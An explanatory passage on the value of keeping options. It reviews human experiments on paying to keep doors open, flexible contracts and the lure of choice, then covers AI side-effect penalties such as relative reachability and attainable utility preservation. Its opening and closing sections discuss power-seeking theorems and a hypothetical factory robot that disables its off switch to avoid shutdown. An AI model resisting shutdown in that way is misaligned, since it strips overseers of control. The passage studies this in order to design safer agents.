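Nobody expects a real agent's goals to be chosen at random. Thorstad objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the designers of artificial agents, and so describe what would happen if the designers used no judgement. Turner and colleagues agree that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that gives the agent no harmful reason to seek power.

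Suppose shutdown is best for only one goal in 100, as in the example with 99 other states. If designers succeed 80 per cent of the time in building an agent that accepts shutdown, and the agent's goal is effectively random when they fail, about 20 per cent of agents will resist shutdown instead of 99 per cent. If designers succeed only half the time, about 50 per cent will resist. The 99 per cent figure comes from the theorems, which don't estimate how often designers succeed. Tarsney thinks the exact figure matters less when the possible harm is catastrophic, because a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power would already be alarming.

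## What do experiments with people and with artificial agents show?

Experimenters can put a price on an option and see who pays it. The results don't establish how much it would be rational to pay, because people make mistakes and have motives that the theory leaves out. But a well-designed experiment can separate some motives from others, such as a wish for flexibility from a dislike of losing things.

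### Paying to keep doors open

Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, built a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room. A player has a fixed number of clicks. Each click inside a room earns her a few cents, in an amount that varies at random. Clicking on a door moves her to that room but earns nothing, so each switch uses up a click that could have earned money.

For some players, the doors never changed. For others, each click shrank the two doors they weren't using by a fifteenth of their original width, and a door left unused for 15 clicks disappeared permanently. One click on a shrinking door restored it to full size, so these players had to use clicks to keep their options open.

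In the first experiment, 157 people had 100 clicks each. All three rooms paid an average of 3 cents, but the players didn't know this. Players whose doors could vanish switched rooms 16.7 times on average, compared with 7.5 times for those with permanent doors. They gave up 14 per cent of what they could have earned by staying in one room, compared with 8 per cent for the other group.

Some of this switching was sensible, because a player who doesn't know what the rooms pay has reason to sample them and to keep a door open until she has finished. But those reasons weaken as the clicks run out. In the last ten clicks, players with vanishing doors still switched 1.3 times on average, compared with 0.75 times for the others.

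The second experiment tested whether players' ignorance of the payoffs explained the difference. The rooms now paid an average of 6 cents, and each player had 50 clicks. Some players practised first without pay. Others read in the instructions that all three rooms had the same average payoff, and saw a graph of how much each room's payoffs varied. This information reduced switching overall, but players still switched more when doors could vanish, by about as much as before.

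Players with permanent doors stopped visiting their least favourite room after about 10 clicks, while players with vanishing doors continued until about click 27. If ten clicks are enough to decide against a room, players probably made most of the later visits to keep a door open rather than to learn what was behind it. A few players entered a room, clicked once and went straight back, which uses three clicks to get one payment. This was rare, but about five times as common when doors could vanish.

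In the next experiment, Shin and Ariely charged some players 3 cents for each switch, on top of the lost click. Players with vanishing doors again switched more often, 13.3 times against 5.4. The fee cut average switching from 10.8 to 6.7, a fall of nearly 40 per cent, though with 86 participants this narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Shin and Ariely call it a slight reduction in response to a doubled cost. But they also list the average payment in this experiment as 10 cents a click, in which case the fee raised the cost of switching by only 30 per cent. So people may be more sensitive to the price of keeping options than the paper suggests.

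### When a lost door can come back

The fourth experiment tested why players kept the doors open. Some players could bring back a vanished door by clicking on a box above where it had been, and the same click took them into the room. Bringing back a door cost 0, 6 or 30 cents, depending on the group.

If players can restore a vanished door for free, they lose nothing by letting it vanish. A player who wants only flexibility should then behave as if the doors were permanent, but one who dislikes seeing options disappear will still try to keep the doors from vanishing.

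| Condition | Average number of switches |
|---|---|
| Doors never vanish | 6.1 |
| Doors vanish for good | 12.8 |
| Doors vanish, free to restore | 10.4 |
| Doors vanish, 6 cents to restore | 13.0 |
| Doors vanish, 30 cents to restore | 12.1 |

Players who could restore doors for free switched significantly more often than players with permanent doors, although the two games offered the same possibilities. Switching also did not rise steadily with the fee, which it should have done if players were protecting their future choices. Shin and Ariely conclude that loss aversion explains the behaviour better than a desire for flexibility.

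The experiment is good evidence that something besides flexibility influenced the players, but weaker evidence that flexibility had no effect. Free restoration removed about a third of the extra switching. With 91 people divided among five groups, that reduction could be due to chance, or it could be the part of the behaviour that flexibility explains. Some players may also not have realised that free restoration made their efforts pointless.

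To check whether shrinking doors simply caught people's attention, Shin and Ariely varied how noticeable the shrinking was in a separate test. This made no visible difference. They also found that players in the second experiment were four times as likely to give up first on a room they knew less about, which they take as a sign that people become attached to rooms they have used. But players presumably click more in rooms they like, so they would tend to know least about the room they gave up first even without any attachment.

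Players who could restore doors for free were not at risk of losing an option, so the gap between losses and gains that arises without loss aversion can't explain their behavior.

### Paying for a flexible contract

Dean and McNeill (2014), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice: an Experimental Analysis*, tested whether people will pay for flexibility when no option is about to disappear. They hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to add pairs of three-digit numbers. A "Low" contract offered a low payment for reaching a low target, a "High" contract offered a high payment for reaching a high target, and a "Flex" contract let the worker aim for either. One Flex contract paid 20 cents for 20 correct sums and 40 cents for 50. Workers first tried assigned contracts, then said how much they would pay to have one contract instead of another.

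A worker may value the Flex contract because she can't predict how tired she will be. Suppose the effort of each sum offsets 0.4 cents of her pay on a good day and 0.9 cents on a bad one, and good and bad days are equally likely. After subtracting her effort, she gains 20 cents from 50 sums on a good day and 12 cents from 20 sums. On a bad day, 50 sums aren't worth the effort, but 20 sums still gain her 2 cents. The High contract is therefore worth 10 cents to her on average, the Low contract 7 and the Flex contract 11. She should pay up to 1 cent to have Flex instead of High. If she knew every day would be good, she should pay nothing extra for Flex.

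Dean and McNeill report that 48 per cent of subjects who avoided plainly inferior choices had a strict preference for flexibility, meaning that they would pay for Flex over both Low and High. That figure counts subjects who showed the preference for some parameter values. In the main analysis, the share was 35 per cent. These figures exclude the 48 per cent of all subjects who failed the test for inferior choices. Including them raises the 35 per cent to 43, though some of that increase may come from careless answers.

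Ninety-four per cent of the subjects made choices consistent with monotonicity. This means few of them would pay to have fewer options. It isn't a demanding test, because adding up numbers offers little temptation.

The experiment also tests Ahn and Sarver's requirement that someone who pays for an option must sometimes use it. Workers who paid for Flex over Low were more likely to aim for the high target, and those who paid for Flex over High were more likely to aim for the low one. Conversely, among workers who were not indifferent, 96 per cent of those who used the low target preferred Flex to High, and 83 per cent of those who used the high target preferred Flex to Low.

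In another experiment, Dean and McNeill made the number of sums in the high target random. Workers learned the number after choosing a contract but before starting work. More workers then preferred flexibility, which is evidence that uncertainty causes the preference. They were probably unsure how they would feel about the effort rather than whether they could finish in time. Few came close to the time limit, and those who did were somewhat less likely to want the Flex contract.

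These workers behaved much more like Kreps's diner than Shin and Ariely's players did. They paid for options they later used, and they wanted flexibility more when they faced more uncertainty. The two experiments are compatible because people can value flexibility for good reasons and also dislike watching an option disappear.

### Choosing to have a choice

People also seek choices that can't improve the result. Bown, Read and Summers (2002) found in *The lure of choice* that people are more likely to pick an item when it is offered as part of a pair than when it is offered alone.

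Bown's doctoral thesis, *The lure of choice* (2006), continues this work and describes an experiment about nightclubs. Participants imagined taking a taxi to the north or south of a town. Club Cherish cost £4 and played poor music, Club Diesel cost £12 and played enjoyable music, and Club Atom cost £15 for music no better than Diesel's. In a preliminary test with 48 people, nobody chose Atom, and participants divided almost equally between Cherish and Diesel.

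Bown then placed Atom on the same side of town as Diesel for half of the 150 participants, and as Cherish for the other half. All the participants chose a direction and then a club.

| Location of Club Atom | Chose Cherish | Chose Diesel | Chose Atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near Diesel | 36% | 60% | 4% |
| Near Cherish | 45% | 36% | 19% |

In both groups, 64 per cent of people went to the side with two clubs. Of those who heard that Atom was near Cherish, 19 per cent ended up at Atom, although the other side of town offered the same enjoyment for £3 less.

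Monotonicity doesn't require this. It implies that {Cherish, Atom} is at least as good as {Cherish}, but doesn't compare {Cherish, Atom} with {Diesel}, because neither menu contains the other. A person who knows that she prefers Diesel has no reason to give it up for a choice between two clubs she likes less.

Bown notes a more sensible motive, which is that having another club nearby helps if the first turns out to be dull. She therefore ran a similar experiment with savings accounts, where participants knew the interest rates and notice periods in advance. The psychologists Chan and Feldman, summarising her result in their *Reply to PCIRR decision letter reviews #595* (2024), write that an account was again more popular when its bank offered a second one. They report the same pattern for gambles in an imaginary casino.

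In one of Bown's earlier experiments with gambles, adding another inferior option to a pair didn't attract significantly more people. People may like having some choice without wanting as much as possible. If so, the liking for choice wouldn't lead them to accumulate options indefinitely.

Bown and colleagues also used a version of the Monty Hall puzzle with four doors, one of which hides a prize. The player picks a door, the host opens a different, empty door, and the player can stay with her first choice or switch to either of the other two. If the host always opens an empty door, her first choice wins a quarter of the time and each of the others wins three-eighths of the time. Deciding to switch before picking a new door doesn't affect the odds, but players who could do so were more likely to switch, so here the attraction of choice led more people to the better decision.

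In *Is the lure of choice reflected in market prices?*, Siddiqi (2009) used the same puzzle in an experimental market. When individuals showed the bias, market prices reflected it, so trading alone wasn't enough to remove it.

Bown and colleagues' findings were widely cited, but Savage (2024), in *Replicating the "lure of choice" phenomenon*, said that there had been no direct replication. Savage approved Chan and Feldman's plan to test about 1,000 people online. Chan and Feldman would count the replication as successful if results in at least three of the four scenarios were in the same direction as the original findings.

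### Giving options too much weight

People might also be right to value an option but wrong about how much. Gorji, Donkers and Dellaert (2024), in *A behavioral option value model of consumer product set choice*, divide the value of a menu into two parts. One is the utility a consumer expects if she has to choose now. The other is the option value, the extra utility she expects from choosing after she learns more. A consumer who reasons correctly gives both parts the same weight. Gorji and colleagues let the weight on option value vary:

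value of the menu = value if choosing now + w × option value

They thought w could be below 1, because imagining future choices is difficult, or above 1, because people like to stay in control. In four experiments, they found that consumers gave option value too much weight.

In the prize example, a menu is worth 0.5 without learning, and the rest of its value is option value. With w at 1.5 instead of 1, losing the third prize lowers the menu's value by 0.125 instead of 0.083, and gaining a fourth raises it by 0.075 instead of 0.05. Both changes are half as large again, so the ratio of loss to gain stays the same. But at a price of 0.06, an agent with w at 1 would pay only to keep the third prize, while an agent with w at 1.5 would also buy a fourth. Overweighting option value can therefore lead an agent to buy new options when it should only keep existing ones.

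Multiplying option value by 1.5 can't explain every mistake described above. If a person knows exactly how much she likes each nightclub, option value is zero, so the multiplier has no effect.

### Would people pay more to keep an option than to gain it?

Neither of these sets of experiments answers this directly. Players in Shin and Ariely's door game paid to keep doors open, and workers in Dean and McNeill's experiments chose among contracts that differed in flexibility. The tasks and payments were too different to compare the results usefully.

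A direct test would offer the same menus at the same price to two groups. One group would start with three doors and lose one unless they paid 5 cents. The other would start with two doors and could add the third for 5 cents. Kreps's theory predicts that the same proportion of each group would pay. If a larger proportion paid to keep the third door than to add it, that would be evidence of loss aversion.

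The option has to be the same in both groups, because a third prize is worth more than a fourth even to someone without loss aversion. If a person would pay 0.10 to keep the third prize but only 0.083 to gain it, the 0.017 difference comes from something other than the menu.

Shin and Ariely came close to such a test when they charged players a fee to restore vanished doors. A player who pays 6 cents to bring back a door is buying an option she no longer has. But Shin and Ariely compared how often players in each group switched doors, not how often they bought doors back.

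### Charging software agents for lost options

Researchers have developed two penalties, the first in 2018, to make software agents more cautious. One applies only when an agent loses options, while the other also applies when it gains them.

The penalty for losses comes from Krakovna and colleagues, whose agents faced the tests with sushi and a vase. If the agent has brought about situation x, and the baseline situation is b, the *relative reachability* penalty is the average, over every possible state s, of

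max [R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0]

Here R(x; s) measures how easily the agent could get from x to s, and the zero ensures that states that have become easier to reach don't reduce the penalty. In both tests, whether the agent behaved well depended on the baseline.

The measure R also accounts for chance. If γ, the discount factor for delay, is 1, R is the agent's best possible chance of ever reaching the state. For example, if a repair works half the time and the agent can try it only once, the repaired state scores 0.5. If γ is 0.9 and the repair takes three steps, the state scores 0.5 × 0.9³, or about 0.36.

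A more general version gives partial credit of e^(−δ) for reaching a similar state, where δ measures how different the two states are. Suppose an agent breaks a vase but could replace it with one for which δ is 0.1. The strict version treats the original state as completely lost, while the general one, with γ at 1, still gives it a score of about 0.90, so the penalty for breaking the vase is about a tenth as large. The size of the penalty therefore depends on which differences the designer thinks are important.

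### Charging for gains as well

Turner introduced *attainable utility preservation*, which penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve a range of auxiliary goals, whether for better or for worse. A simple version of this penalty gives act a the score

task reward − λ × average of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

where Qᵢ(a) is how well the agent could go on to achieve auxiliary goal i after act a, and Qᵢ(nothing) is how well it could do so after doing nothing. The designer chooses λ, the weight of the penalty. The vertical bars make every change count as positive.

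Turner's example is a factory robot. Suppose it has three auxiliary goals: keeping the floor clean, stacking crates and delivering parts. If it does nothing, it could achieve these to a degree of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, respectively. Spilling paint would reduce the figure for the clean floor to 0.2, and fetching a ladder would raise the figure for stacking crates to 0.9. With λ at 1, the penalty is 0.20 for spilling the paint and 0.13 for fetching the ladder. A penalty for losses alone would be the same for the paint and zero for the ladder.

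The goals on the list don't have to resemble what the designers want. Turner reports, with some surprise, that randomly generated goals still produced cautious and effective behaviour in *gridworlds*, simple environments made of squares. He hopes an agent that can still achieve random goals will also be able to achieve the right one once its designers work out what it is.

A rough calculation suggests why this might work and when it might not. Suppose there are 100 possible states, and each of ten auxiliary goals is to reach a state chosen at random. An act that rules out 30 states has a 97 per cent chance of blocking at least one goal, but the chance is only about 10 per cent for an act that rules out a single state. Random goals are therefore good at detecting large losses, but they can miss the destruction of one thing that people care about. Relative reachability would always register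 that loss, though only as a penalty of 0.01, because it gives every state the same weight.

Turner also tested the method in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to their neighbours. He reports that it avoided side effects there with little extra computation and without making the agent worse at its task.

These results show that designers can produce cautious behaviour by penalising incautious behaviour. They aren't evidence that an agent without the penalty would prefer keeping options to gaining them. To test that, researchers would have to leave out the penalty and separately measure how much reward an agent gave up to avoid irreversible acts and how much it gave up to accumulate resources.

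### How the penalties differ from a preference for flexibility

Neither penalty makes an agent behave like one that is unsure of its values. We can see this by applying each penalty to the agent that holds prizes A, B and C, using auxiliary goals that give each prize a random utility between 0 and 1.

| Change to the menu | Effect on the menu's value under uncertainty | Penalty for losses only | Penalty for losses and gains |
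|---|---|---|---|
| Losing C | −0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Gaining D | +0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |
| Swapping C for D | 0 | 0.050 | 0.100 |

An agent with a preference for flexibility would welcome D and wouldn't care about the swap. If an agent is penalized only for losses, the penalty gives it no reason to seek D, and it would refuse the swap because C is better than D for some of the auxiliary goals. In this respect it resembles a loss-averse person, although it wasn't given any feelings about loss. An agent penalized for gains as well would avoid all three changes, especially the swap.

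### An agent that could avoid being switched off

The difference between the penalties matters in practice if gaining options means escaping human control. Suppose a supervisor is about to switch off the factory robot, and the robot could disable the switch. If the robot stays on, it can achieve its three auxiliary goals to a degree of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, as before, but if it is switched off, it can achieve none of them. Staying on would also let it finish its task, which is worth 0.5.

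In a baseline where the robot does nothing, it is switched off, so disabling the switch only adds to what it can do. A penalty for losses alone is therefore zero, and the robot disables the switch. If the penalty also covers gains, it is 0.63 with λ at 1, which is more than the task is worth, so the robot lets the supervisor switch it off. But with λ at 0.5, the penalty is only 0.32, and the robot disables the switch.

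The result also depends on the baseline. If the designer compares each outcome with what the robot can do today, being switched off counts as a loss of 0.63, while disabling the switch changes nothing. Both penalties then give the robot another reason to resist. A designer who wants a robot to accept being switched off therefore has to penalize gains, choose the right baseline and set the penalty high enough. Turner says he doesn't offer a method that reliably prevents agents from seeking power.

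### An agent that will learn its goal later

Turner also describes avoiding side effects as a game between a person and a machine, in which the person tells the machine its objective only later. Until then, the machine maximises its expected performance over all the objectives that seem plausible. Its situation is very close to that of Kreps's diner, except that the machine learns the person's preferences rather than its own.

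Such a machine has a reason to avoid irreversible damage, but it can also have a reason to acquire things. Suppose the factory robot will learn tomorrow whether to paint or varnish some shelves. The two jobs are equally likely, and doing the right one earns 1 point. The robot has paint but no varnish. Fetching varnish today subtracts 0.2 points, and tomorrow will be too late. Having varnish raises the robot's expected score by 0.5, so fetching it brings a net gain of 0.3.

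If painting and varnishing are also the two auxiliary goals and λ is 1, penalising both losses and gains gives fetching the varnish a penalty of 0.5. The robot would then leave the varnish where it is and be unable to do its job half the time. Penalising losses alone would let it fetch the varnish, but would also let it disable its switch. The designer could avoid this choice by penalising only some gains, but would first have to know which gains are dangerous.
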